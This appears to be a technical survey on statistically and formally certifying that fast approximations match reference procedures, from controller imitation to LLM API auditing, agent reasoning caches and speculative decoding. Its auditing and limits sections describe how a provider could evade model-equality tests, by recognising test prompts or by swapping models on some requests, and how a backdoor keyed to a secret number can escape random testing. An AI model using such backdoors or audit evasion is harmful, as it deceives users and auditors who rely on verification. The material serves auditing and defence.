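| Disagreements in 1,000 samples | Exact limit | Hoeffding's limit |
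|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 13.9% |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare disagreements because it uses only the range of the values, here 0 to 1, and a value that is almost always 0 varies much less than that range allows. Certifying a disagreement rate of at most 0.3% from a sample with no disagreements takes about 166,000 samples with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 1,000 with the exact calculation. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for averages of quantities that aren't yes-or-no, such as the reward per run, where the exact calculation doesn't apply.

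### Validating an imitated controller

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) uses Hoeffding's inequality to validate a network that imitates a robust model predictive controller designed to tolerate input errors.

Each sample is a whole run. The run starts from a random state, and the network controls the system until the backup controller can take over. The network is compared with the MPC controller at every state along the way, and the run passes if the error never exceeds the tolerance. The states within a run depend on each other, so they can't be counted as separate samples, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent ones.

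The example was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. The goal was 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs would pass. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. The margin t at that sample size is 0.87 percentage points, so the certified share is 99.00%, which just meets the target. The whole procedure, including generating the training data, took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 710 for the reference procedure.

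Most of those runs were unnecessary. By the exact calculation, 1,000 runs with at most two failures would support the same claim. At the observed failure rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 1.3 failures on average.

The validation rule also doesn't account for repeated checks. If the check fails, Hertneck and colleagues add more runs and check again, and if it keeps failing, they retrain the network and start over. Every check is another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck. With 50 independent checks that each have a 1% chance of passing a bad controller, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 1% among all the planned checks. This makes no practical difference to the reactor result, since about 350 runs would have failed if the true share were 99%, and only about 45 did. But *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive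 Control* (2023), a review, describes a later method that also trains networks on more and more sample runs until the guarantee is satisfactory.

### A probability computed from the weights

*SimCert* also bounds how often two networks differ by more than ε, but it needs their weights and draws no samples. The user specifies a distribution of inputs, and the tool works in two steps:

1. It tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer, as in differential verification. This gives two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the true difference and one that is never below it.
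2. It bounds the probability that either linear function leaves the range from -ε to ε.

The second step is manageable because the mean and variance of a linear function are easy to compute when the inputs are independent. The tool then applies Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance σ^2 as well as the largest deviation from the mean, M:

P(Z - E[Z] ≥ t) ≤ e^(-t^2/(2σ^2 + 2Mt/3))

Compression usually changes a network's output by a small and fairly steady amount, so the variance is low and a variance-based bound is tighter than Hoeffding's.

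In the paper's example, ε is 0.5, the single input x is uniform between -1 and 1, and the difference between the networks' outputs lies between 0.09x - 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality proves that the networks are within ε of each other with probability at least 13.9%, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. Calculating directly from the same two lines gives at least 77.8%, because the upper line never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one is above -0.5 whenever x is above -0.56. This direct calculation is harder with hundreds of inputs, but the example shows how loose both inequalities can be.

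The largest test used image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 units. The researchers pruned each network and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. The table shows the largest change in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, for which each method still gave a guarantee.

| Share pruned | ε | Proof for every input (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% of inputs, Hoeffding | 99.99% of inputs, SimCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
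| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Giving up 0.01% of the inputs increases the range by 9 to 20% compared with a proof for every input. The gain is modest, so a user who can accept a slightly smaller range would do better with the full proof. On networks for handwritten digits, SimCert's range at 99.99% was 44 to 53% larger than Hoeffding's.

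The method assumes feedforward ReLU networks and independent, bounded inputs. Independence is reasonable for random noise added to an image, but neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly related, and so are the speed and position of an aircraft. The certificate therefore applies to noise around a given image and doesn't give the rate of disagreement on the images a camera will take.

### When the reference doesn't repeat itself

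Counting disagreements is misleading if the reference procedure gives different answers to the same input. Language models do this by design when they pick each token at random. They can also do it at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 temperature-0 runs of one Qwen model on the same input gave 80 different outputs.

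The cause is rounding error, which varies with the order in which the computer adds numbers. That order depends on how many other requests the server is processing. A tiny change in the scores can swap two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the text may then differ. Special software can keep the order of the additions constant, but the results can still differ between types of graphics processor.

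It is tempting to ask whether the fast policy matches the reference as often as the reference matches itself. But the random reference procedure discussed earlier, which gives one answer (A) 70% of the time and another (B) 30%, matches itself only 58% of the time. A fast policy that always answers A matches it 70% of the time, which looks better than perfect although the policy never gives the answer B. A sound comparison also has to include how often the fast policy matches itself:

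(reference with itself) + (fast policy with itself) - 2 × (reference with fast policy)

Here this is 0.58 + 1 - 1.4 = 0.18. For two identical distributions it is 0.

### Testing a served model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this formula to whole texts. A provider may serve a compressed version of an openly available model without telling its customers. The published weights are then the reference procedure, and the provider's version is the fast policy. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from both and scores each pair of answers by the number of positions where their tokens match. With these scores in place of exact matches, the formula estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy.

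The estimated distance is rarely exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large it could be by chance. One way to find out is to pool the two sets of answers, split them at random many times, and recompute the distance for each split. If the real split gives a larger distance than 95% of the random ones, the tester reports a difference.

Requiring exact matches would work badly, because two long random texts are almost never identical. Comparing letter frequencies at each position works with small samples but misses some differences. For example, if one model answers AA or BB with equal probability and another picks each letter by a separate coin flip, both have the same frequencies at each position, so the distance is 0 even though only the second model ever answers AB or BA.

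In experiments with 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Power was much lower when the only change was storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. One service's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

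However, passing the test does not certify that a service is equivalent. The test's null hypothesis is that the two models are equal, so a small sample makes passing easier. At a power of 77%, 23% of altered models pass. With the 3/n bound, by contrast, a small sample gives a weak guarantee. Certifying that two distributions are close would require an upper limit on the distance between them.

A dishonest provider can also make detection harder by recognising test questions or by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers both. If a provider replaces the model on a random tenth of requests, the squared distance above shrinks to a hundredth of what it would be if every request were affected. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the provider cannot single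 them out. The test takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among the reference model's own answers. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

### Sharing the random seed

A verifier can run much stronger tests if the provider reveals the random seed for each answer. Most serving software picks a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the verifier has the same weights and seed, it can recreate the noise. Suppose two tokens score 2.0 and 1.5, and the noise is 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider returns the second token. If the provider returned the first, the gap of 0.3 would be too large to be a rounding error.

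The method from Karvonen and colleagues averages these gaps over many tokens. Honest providers matched the verifier on more than 98% of tokens. The method detected models with weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, compression of the model's stored intermediate results, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens because a slightly altered model usually returns the same token as the original.

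The shared seed also lets a verifier detect a compressed model whose randomness has been adjusted to hide the compression. A verifier without the seed can measure how improbable the tokens are on average under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a compressed model's randomness until this average matched the reference model's. The simpler test then did little better than guessing, but the test with the shared seed still worked.

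Someone still has to decide how much variation is acceptable. For one Qwen model, switching between two standard software packages made about as much difference as compressing the model's intermediate results. Karvonen and colleagues left one of the packages out of their main set of honest examples. If they had included it, their test would have had to tolerate some compression too.

### Looking for near-ties

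Users of a closed model can't see its weights, but they can check whether the model changes over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which the two best first tokens are so close that the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, even at temperature 0. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing.

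They found such prompts for 78% of 131 services by sending short random prompts three times each. Checking five of them, three times each, gave a score of 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The test from Gao and colleagues, set to temperature 0, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes while monitoring 53 services for 23 days, and one provider confirmed in its public change log that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

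Near-ties reveal changes quickly because top-1 equivalence fails there first. For the same reason, the results don't measure how much ordinary answers have changed. The method detected the effect of a single training step, which may make no noticeable difference to users. It also compares a service only with its own past, so one that was wrong from the start and stays the same will pass.

### Where the bounds stop applying

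**Rare inputs.** Suppose one input in a thousand is an emergency, and the fast policy gets every emergency wrong but matches the reference procedure on all other inputs. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no emergencies. Testers would then certify a disagreement rate of at most 0.3%, which is correct but hides the fact that the policy fails in every emergency. Testers who know which inputs matter should draw a separate sample of each kind, such as 1,000 emergencies, but they can't do this for dangers nobody has thought of.

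A disagreement rate measured on samples applies only to the distribution they came from. If a policy disagrees with the reference procedure in every emergency and nowhere else, its disagreement rate will rise to 10% if emergencies later make up a tenth of the inputs. In general, if no input becomes more than w times as likely as it was during the test, the disagreement rate grows by at most a factor of w. If new kinds of input appear, the test gives no limit on the disagreement rate. A closed loop can change the distribution by itself, because the fast policy's errors lead to states that the reference procedure would never reach. Hertneck and colleagues avoid this by sampling runs of the network instead of runs of the original controller.

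The 3/n bound holds only if the policy was fixed before the test inputs were drawn. A policy that memorises its 1,000 training examples agrees with the reference on all of them and may be wrong everywhere else. Choosing among candidates by their test results also weakens the bound, but less severely. If developers test 100 policies on the same 1,000 inputs and pick one with no disagreements, the upper limit on its disagreement rate at 95% confidence rises from 0.3% to about 0.76%, because ln(100/0.05), which is about 7.6, replaces ln(1/0.05), which is about 3.

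An attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. For the network that fails only above 2.99, an attacker would send x = 3. The supplier of the fast policy could also deliberately hide a fault, for example by making the policy misbehave only when the input contains a secret 40-digit number. A billion random tests would have about a 1 in 10^31 chance of hitting that number. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant a difference that no efficient test can find by running the network.

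Checking a random share of real requests after the fast policy has answered them avoids some of these problems. The inputs come from actual use, and a provider can't behave better during the test because it doesn't know which answers will be checked. Checking 1% of a million requests gives 10,000 samples. If the fast policy and the reference procedure agree on all of them, that is enough to certify a disagreement rate of at most 0.03% over that period. But an attacker who uses a planted fault only once has a 99% chance of avoiding the check.

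## Reusing the cached reasoning of language-model agents

Language-model agents often reason through nearly the same task many times. A cache stores the result of one round of reasoning so that the agent can reuse it for similar requests. The cached item is the fast policy, and the model's live reasoning is the reference procedure. Developers generally cannot prove that a cached item is equivalent to a language model's live reasoning, but they can restrict when the agent uses the item, check what it returns, and fall back on live reasoning when a check fails.

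| What the cache stores | What decides that a new request is close enough | How reuse can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A whole answer | Similarity between the two texts | Similar questions have different answers |
| A plan template | A matching keyword or situation | Jobs with the same keyword need different steps |
| A program | Text similarity, or the model's own judgement | The program contains a value or an assumption from the old request |

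### Whole answers

A semantic cache stores questions and their answers. An embedding model converts each question into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a new question's list is close enough to a stored question's list, the cache returns the stored answer without running the language model.

Similar meaning is a poor guide to whether two questions have the same answer. *CPU-ARC* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how many divisors 196 has. The answer is still 9 when rewording changes most of the question's text, but replacing 196 with 144 changes only two digits and makes the answer 15.

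A single similarity threshold works badly for a semantic cache because right and wrong matches have heavily overlapping similarity scores, and the best threshold varies widely from one cached entry to another. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) summarises these findings, which motivated vCache, a semantic cache that Schroeder and colleagues presented in 2025. vCache learns a separate rule for each entry from feedback on earlier matches, and the user sets δ, the highest acceptable error rate.

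A cache can keep to such a limit by asking the model often enough. Suppose the stored answer is right for a new question with probability at least c. If the cache returns it with probability s and asks the model otherwise, the chance of a wrong answer is at most s(1 - c), since the model's own answer counts as right. Keeping this below δ requires

s ≤ δ/(1 - c).

With δ = 0.02, the cache may reuse the answer one time in five if c = 0.9, and every time if c = 0.98.

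The guarantee depends on the estimate of c, which comes from earlier questions. That estimate is reliable only if new questions resemble the earlier ones, the statistical model that turns a similarity score into a probability fits, and the check for whether a cached answer matches the one the model would have given is accurate. The guarantee limits how often cached answers disagree with the model's own, not how often they are wrong. It is a statistical claim of equivalence that holds on average across requests, not for each one.

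In practice, the error limit δ seems to hold. *MVR-cache* (2026) reports error rates below δ for vCache and for its own method. But caches that keep to a strict limit rarely reuse answers. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) tested vCache with δ = 1%. On prompts from LmArena, a site where people compare chatbots, vCache answered about 6.7% of requests from the cache and made roughly half the permitted errors. On pairs of similar questions from Quora, it answered 0.4% from the cache.

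If the error rate counts all requests, including those the model answered live, then 6.7% cached answers and 0.57% errors mean that about one cached answer in twelve was wrong. That is a much higher error rate for cached answers than δ suggests.

### Plan templates and single steps

An agent's answer often depends on data outside the request, such as a company's latest accounts, so a stored answer can be wrong even for an identical question. The plan for finding the answer may still work. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) remove the names and numbers from the record of a successful run and store the remaining template under a keyword, such as "mean calculation". When a new request has exactly the same keyword, a small model adapts the template to it. Otherwise, a large model plans from scratch.

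The method matches keywords because comparing whole questions gave too much weight to details such as company names. On the paper's benchmarks, it cut costs by 50.31% on average and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of always using the large model. However, a plain average and an average weighted by sales could both have the keyword "mean calculation", and the template for one gives the wrong result for the other. The small model may detect the difference when it adapts the plan, but this is not guaranteed.

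*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) caches single steps for simulated robots. In one analysis, a robot that had just gone to grasp an object next put it in a container 59.7% of the time. The cache stores such pairs of steps, each with a guard that records the lowest and highest values of a few quantities, such as the number of objects held, at which the second step has followed the first. If the current situation is outside any of these ranges, the cache doesn't propose that step. If no step passes, the robot waits for the language model. The model also runs in the background and replaces a cached step when it produces a different one.

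These guards are useful but unproven. For example, if one step followed another at times 40 and 200, the guard also accepts that step at time 120, when it may be wrong.

Kim and colleagues are among the few who measured agreement at each moment as well as task success. They compared the robots' current step with the step GPT-5 would have chosen in the same state, and subtracted the share of mismatches from the share of matches. When GPT-5 also maintained the cache, the score reached about 0.52, or agreement about 76% of the time. The robots still completed 93% of their tasks, compared with 90% when GPT-5 planned every step. Similar success is weak evidence of equivalence here, because fetching two objects in the opposite order usually does no harm.

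### How SkillCache compiles a run

SkillCache, the system from Ni and colleagues, turns a whole run into a "capsule" of programs and written steps. It works as follows:

1. **Trace.** The agent follows the skill's instructions once in the ordinary way. The system records its tool calls, their results and errors, and the agent's messages.
2. **Compilation.** A second agent reads the skill, the request and the record. It drops failed attempts, turns mechanical work into programs, and leaves judgements as written steps. Values that depend on the request, such as file names, become named inputs.
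3. **Structure gate.** Ordinary software checks that the parts fit together. For example, no program may read a value before another program has produced it.
4. **Program gate.** The software checks that each program parses or builds in the task's environment.
5. **Replay gate.** The software runs the whole plan in a fresh copy of the environment, with the input values from the original run. If a program fails, the compiling agent gets the error messages and repairs the capsule.
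6. **Reuse.** For a later request, the model reads the capsule's description, decides whether it applies, and supplies the inputs. An executor then runs the programs one after another and returns to the model only for a judgement, a missing value or a failed program.

The compiling agent has three attempts to pass the gates. If all three fail, the system tries to write a plain procedure without programs. If that also fails, later runs use the original skill.

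During reuse, a program counts as failed if it exits with an error twice, runs out of time or omits a required output. The model then does that step itself, with the original skill still available, and the executor continues with the remaining steps. This happened in 11 of 481 recorded runs.

Ni and colleagues model this on tracing just-in-time compilers, which speed up programs while they run. Suppose a JavaScript program adds x and y in a loop, and both are integers while the compiler records the loop. The compiler then produces fast code for integer addition, with a guard that checks whether both are still integers. If x later becomes the text "2" and y is 3, JavaScript has to return the text "23", which integer addition can't do. The guard fails, and execution returns to the slow interpreter. The switch must preserve the program's meaning, so leaving out a necessary guard is a compiler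 bug.

A just-in-time compiler can use the rules of its language to derive the guard each shortcut needs. SkillCache has no built-in requirement to add such guards, and its compiler is a language model that may not detect its own assumptions. SkillCache treats a program failure as it would a failed guard, but a program can produce a wrong result without failing.

### The savings and the silent errors

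For each of the 87 benchmark tasks, the agent ran the request once, the system compiled the run, and the agent served the same request again in a fresh environment. Ni and colleagues repeated this three times with each of the two Claude models. Compiling all the tasks cost $67 with Sonnet and $116 with Opus. Token savings of 81% with Sonnet and 74% with Opus covered this cost after an average of 1.1 and 1.5 reuses, respectively.

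The average reward barely changed, from 0.538 to 0.546 with Sonnet and from 0.692 to 0.690 with Opus. But the low starting scores mean that many capsules came from runs that had gone wrong. SkillCache can't detect these errors because it has no access to the correct answers, and a faithful capsule would reproduce them.

An earlier variant compiled the capsule from the skill and the request alone, with no trace of a completed run to copy and no replay. On 32 of 84 tasks, a program failed visibly and the model recovered. On 10 others, a program returned a wrong answer without reporting an error, so the fallback never started, and 9 of these tasks scored zero.

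Silent errors can also pass the replay gate. Ni and colleagues changed the requests for 24 of the tasks by rewording them, renaming files, or changing the data or a stated value. The capsules still saved 70–87% of tokens, and average rewards were at least as high as without them. But three of the Sonnet capsules had a program with a value hard-coded from the original request, and they gave wrong answers when that value changed.

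### Whether replay is a certificate

Suppose the first request asks for a price including 20% tax, and the compiled program multiplies the net price by 1.2. Replay succeeds because it uses the original 20% rate. If a later request has a 25% tax rate and a net price of $100, the program returns $120 instead of $125.

A successful replay therefore shows very little about equivalence. It covers only one input and, as Ni and colleagues describe the gate, checks whether the programs fail without comparing their outputs with those of the first run. Even if the gate did compare outputs, one match on a random input would leave a disagreement rate of up to 95% plausible at the 95% confidence level. And the input isn't random, because the compiling agent wrote the programs from that same run.

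Replay is still worth doing as a test because it finds programs that would break, the kind of failure that uses more tokens. It does not find programs that run without error but give wrong results. On the task runs where replay changed the capsule, the repaired version used 59% fewer tokens with Sonnet and 36% fewer with Opus than the first version that had passed the other gates.

An input guard would let the tax program run only if the requested rate is 20%. A better-written program would take the rate as an input, which covers more requests without a guard. A postcondition, a test on the result, could check that the total equals the net price times one plus the requested rate. If either test failed, the model would do the step itself.

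One of the published capsules has both kinds of check. It simulates a computer's cache that uses the S3FIFO rule for discarding old entries. The program stops with an error if the settings name any other rule. After it runs, a second program checks that the figures for individual requests add up to the totals, that the reported hit rate matches those totals, and that the cache isn't over its capacity. These checks catch many mistakes, but a program that reported zero hits for every request would pass them all.

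A postcondition proves that an output is correct only if no wrong output can pass it. When sorting a list, if the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, the list has been sorted correctly, so there is no need to trust the program that sorted it. No comparable test exists for a summary of a contract, so a capsule can only return that step to the model.

Certifying a guarded program would require a proof that it agrees with the skill on every input the guard admits. This is realistic for steps where the skill contains a script. SkillCache's compiler has instructions to reuse such scripts unchanged, so the proof for those steps would only need to show that the program passes them the right values. It isn't possible for steps that relied on the model's judgement, because there is no defined procedure for the program to agree with.

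### Earning trust through repeated runs

*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a shortcut to build up a track record before the agent relies on it. At first the shortcut runs in "shadow mode", where the model reasons as usual and the user gets the model's answer. A verifier that has the correct answer, or can test whether an answer is correct, scores both the model's answer and the shortcut's.

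Suppose a shortcut is worth using if it is right 90% of the time and not if it is right 50% of the time. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies the score by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For a shortcut that is right half the time, the average factor is (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game and has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. An agent that adopts shortcuts when their score reaches 20 therefore accepts a bad one at most 5% of the time. Six right answers in a row are enough to reach that score.

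The accuracy of live reasoning is usually unknown, so Zhou and colleagues bet on the difference between the shortcut and live reasoning on the same question. This difference combines the steps saved with the change in correctness. In one example with Qwen3-8B, there was enough evidence for a shortcut after 33 scored answers.

The certificate shows that the shortcut is useful, but not that it is equivalent to live reasoning. Suppose live reasoning takes four steps and is right 90% of the time, the shortcut takes one step, and an error counts as much as 60 extra steps. The shortcut saves three steps, so it is worth using whenever it is right more than 0.9 - 3/60 = 85% of the time. It may also be much more accurate than live reasoning. On a stream of questions that require combining several facts, shortcuts raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 37.9% to 64.8%. Certification requires a reliable verifier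 and has to start again when the underlying facts change.

### CPU-ARC

Belcak and colleagues also compile one worked solution into a program, but for mathematics and science problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solves a problem, then splits its reasoning into small Python functions and identifies which parts of the question can vary. For a new question, the system finds the most similar stored one. If the similarity meets a threshold, a small language model extracts the new values and the program computes the answer. If it doesn't, or if the program reports an error, the request goes to the large model.

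The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that every solvable problem has a program, with access to a small language model, that correctly answers all problems solvable by the same reasoning. The second is that a language model can write this program from a single problem and its solution. The first assumption is only that a correct program exists, so the cached program could be wrong even if that assumption holds.

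A published example computes the pressure of a gas from its temperature. One function uses the small model to determine whether the temperature is in Celsius or Kelvin, then adds 273 if it is in Celsius. If a similar question gave the temperature as 80 degrees Fahrenheit, about 300 kelvin, the function would use either 353 or 80 because it has no branch for Fahrenheit. With the other values from the example, the answer would be 6,039 or 1,369 kilopascals instead of about 5,129, and the function would not raise an error. A guard that rejects units other than Celsius and Kelvin would send the question to the large model.

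Belcak and colleagues report how often the cache gives the same answer as the model it came from, as judged by other language models. The table shows results for six of their eight problem sets. The column for changed questions gives the share the cache got right when both the wording and the values were new. The build cost is a multiple of the cost of solving the problem once, and the saving per use is a multiple of the cost of using the cache once.

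| Problems | Large model correct | Cache correct | Same answer | Changed questions correct | Build cost | Saving per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 30.5 | 88.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 12.1 | 291.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.8% | 83.8% | 98.5% | 94.0% | 25.1 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K | 98.5% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 92.5% | 83.7 | 16.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 88.0% | 89.0% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 40.8 | 22.9 |
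| SciBench | 85.2% | 88.2% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 29.0 | 83.0 |

The cache's accuracy is less impressive than it looks because it was measured on the problems used to build the cache, and the construction process checked each program against the known correct answer. This probably explains some of the improvement on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The cache and the model disagreed on three of them, and the cache was right on all three.

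Some of the agreement figures also can't be right as they stand. Two procedures that give the same answer on 99.4% of problems can differ in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, but the gap on SciBench is 3 points. The two procedures reportedly always agree on MMLU-Pro, yet their accuracies differ. Either the judges were inconsistent or the columns cover different problems.

The changed questions are the better test of reuse. Over all eight sets and all kinds of change, the cache got between 90.8% and 99.3% right. These rates may be optimistic, because the test used only problems whose original version the cache had answered correctly, and because Claude Opus 4.5 built the cache and also wrote and judged the changed questions. The rates also don't separate wrong answers from errors that would have triggered the fallback.

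An undetected error rate of 8% on new versions would be far too high to claim that the cache is equivalent, though it may be acceptable for a cheap first draft. The cache recovers its construction cost after about 13 uses on AIME problems and 90 on GSM8K, whose simple word problems the large model already solves cheaply.

*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) found a similar weakness in a system that caches small response-generating programs. When only the values in a prompt varied, the cache answered over 97% of prompts, and about 2% of its answers were wrong. When the wording varied too, it answered 84% and was wrong more often.

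### Shortcuts that are exact by construction

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model without changing the distribution of its output. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one.

The acceptance rule follows from the requirement that the result be exact. Let r(a) be the probability that the target model, the reference procedure, assigns to token a, and let f(a) be the draft model's. The draft proposes a with probability f(a). If the system accepts it with probability α(a), it outputs a in this way with probability f(a)α(a). This must not exceed r(a), because a later step can add probability to a token but can't take it away. An acceptance probability also can't exceed 1. The largest value that satisfies both limits is

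α(a) = min(1, r(a)/f(a)).

The probability that token a is drafted and accepted is then min(f(a), r(a)). This falls short of r(a) by max(0, r(a) - f(a)), and the shortfalls of all tokens sum to the probability of a rejection. After a rejection, the system therefore draws a new token with probabilities proportional to the shortfalls, which brings the total probability of each token to exactly r(a).

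Here is the calculation for two tokens, A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Draft model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of accepting a proposal | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | 1 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Added after a rejection | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The system rejects 20% of proposals, all of them A, and replaces each with B. The rejection rate equals the total variation distance between the two models. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that the output follows the target distribution however much the draft model diverges from it. A bad draft model only makes the system slower. *SPEC-RL* (2025) uses the same rule to reuse text that an earlier version of a model generated during training.

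With several proposed tokens, the system accepts them from left to right and discards everything after the first rejection. If it accepts each of k tokens with probability α, one pass of the target model yields 1 + α + α^2 + ... + α^k tokens on average. The 1 is the token that the target model supplies itself, either as a replacement or as an extra one at the end. For α = 0.8 and k = 5 this is about 3.7. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula but a value of 3.4, which is correct for four proposed tokens.)

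The rule is simpler if the target model always takes its highest-scoring token. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps proposed tokens up to the first one that differs from the target's choice. Both versions of the rule are exact in real-number arithmetic, but scoring tokens together can change the order of additions, so rounding may change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

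The same idea works for whole actions. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast model to guess an agent's next action and start carrying it out while the slow agent is still deciding. The system keeps the result only if the slow agent chooses the same action. The guesses were right up to 55% of the time, which reduced waiting times by up to 20%. *LEAP* (2026) describes several related systems, including some that start a predicted tool call early so that its result is ready when the agent needs it.

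For agents, exactness also requires that a wrong guess can be discarded without side effects. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) therefore starts only actions that read data, such as web searches, and excludes those with irreversible effects, such as payments. A wrongly guessed search still costs a little money, but its result can be thrown away.

Robots have the same problem with every movement. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) notes that what a robot observes next depends on the actions it has taken, so a model can't check future actions in parallel as it can with tokens. Kim and colleagues adapted a speculative method to their simulated robots. With GPT-5, its success rate on a puzzle task was 11%, compared with 100% for ordinary planning. They attribute such losses to the time it takes to undo wrong actions.

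These methods are exact because they consult the reference procedure on every decision. They save time but not the reference procedure's computation, and the guesses require extra computation. SkillCache and CPU-ARC save much more because they skip the reasoning, but this also means their errors can go unnoticed.

### Reasoning distilled into direct answers

Developers can also collect answers that a model reached through long reasoning and train a model to give them without the reasoning. The trained model is the fast policy. It needs no similarity search and accepts any question, but there is no program to inspect and no cache miss to trigger the fallback.

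In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu and colleagues trained a model to give directly the answers it had previously reached by reasoning. They sampled several answers to each question and trained only on the questions where the answers mostly agreed. This worked for several reasoning methods but not for step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The filter is sensible for training, but it removes the questions on which the reasoning gave inconsistent answers. A test on the remaining questions will probably overstate how often the direct answers match the reasoned ones on unfiltered questions.

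In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) removed the reasoning a few steps at a time. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers directly with up to 99% accuracy. Each multiplication has one right answer, so accuracy here also measures agreement with a correct reference procedure. That accuracy is impressive for such a small model, but there are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, and a 1% error rate would leave about 8 × 10^15 of them wrong.

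For open-ended questions, direct answers can be as accurate as those from long reasoning without matching them, so developers have to compare answers question by question. They should also run the reasoning procedure several times on each question to see how often its own answers differ. If wrong answers could cause serious harm, the direct answer needs a separate check, and the system should return to long reasoning when that check fails.

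## Keeping a certificate valid after a change

A certificate covers specific versions of the policy and its reference procedure, but most systems soon change. Developers retrain networks, engineers correct tables, and providers replace the models behind their agents. Repeating the whole check is always safe but can take hours, so it helps to know how much of the old evidence still holds.

### What a certificate covers

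| Part of the certificate | Changes that leave it valid | Changes that call for new work |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | None, unless somebody proves that the outputs stay the same | New weights, rules or code |
| Reference procedure | The same outputs as before, or a larger set of permitted outputs | Different outputs, or fewer permitted ones |
| Domain | A smaller domain | A larger domain, though only the added inputs need a check |
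| Relation | A weaker relation, such as a larger ε or a higher δ | A stronger relation, or a new tie-breaking rule |
| Numerical format | Rounding errors that still fit the allowance | Lower precision, or software that adds numbers in a different order |
| Checker | A bug that can only cause false alarms | A bug that can let a false claim pass |

Moving a network from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers makes rounding errors about 8,000 times as large. It also rounds the stored weights, so the network itself changes.

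A bug in the verifier casts doubt on every certificate it has issued, even if neither policy has changed. If the verifier saved its proofs, a small independent program can check them without repeating the search. These proofs can be very large. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unneeded lemmas that the verifier stored during its search. This made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and reduced the time to check them by 30–88%.

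The row about domains applies to proofs but not to statistical certificates. The disagreement rate can be low over all inputs but high in a small group of them, so a team that restricts a policy to that group needs a new sample.

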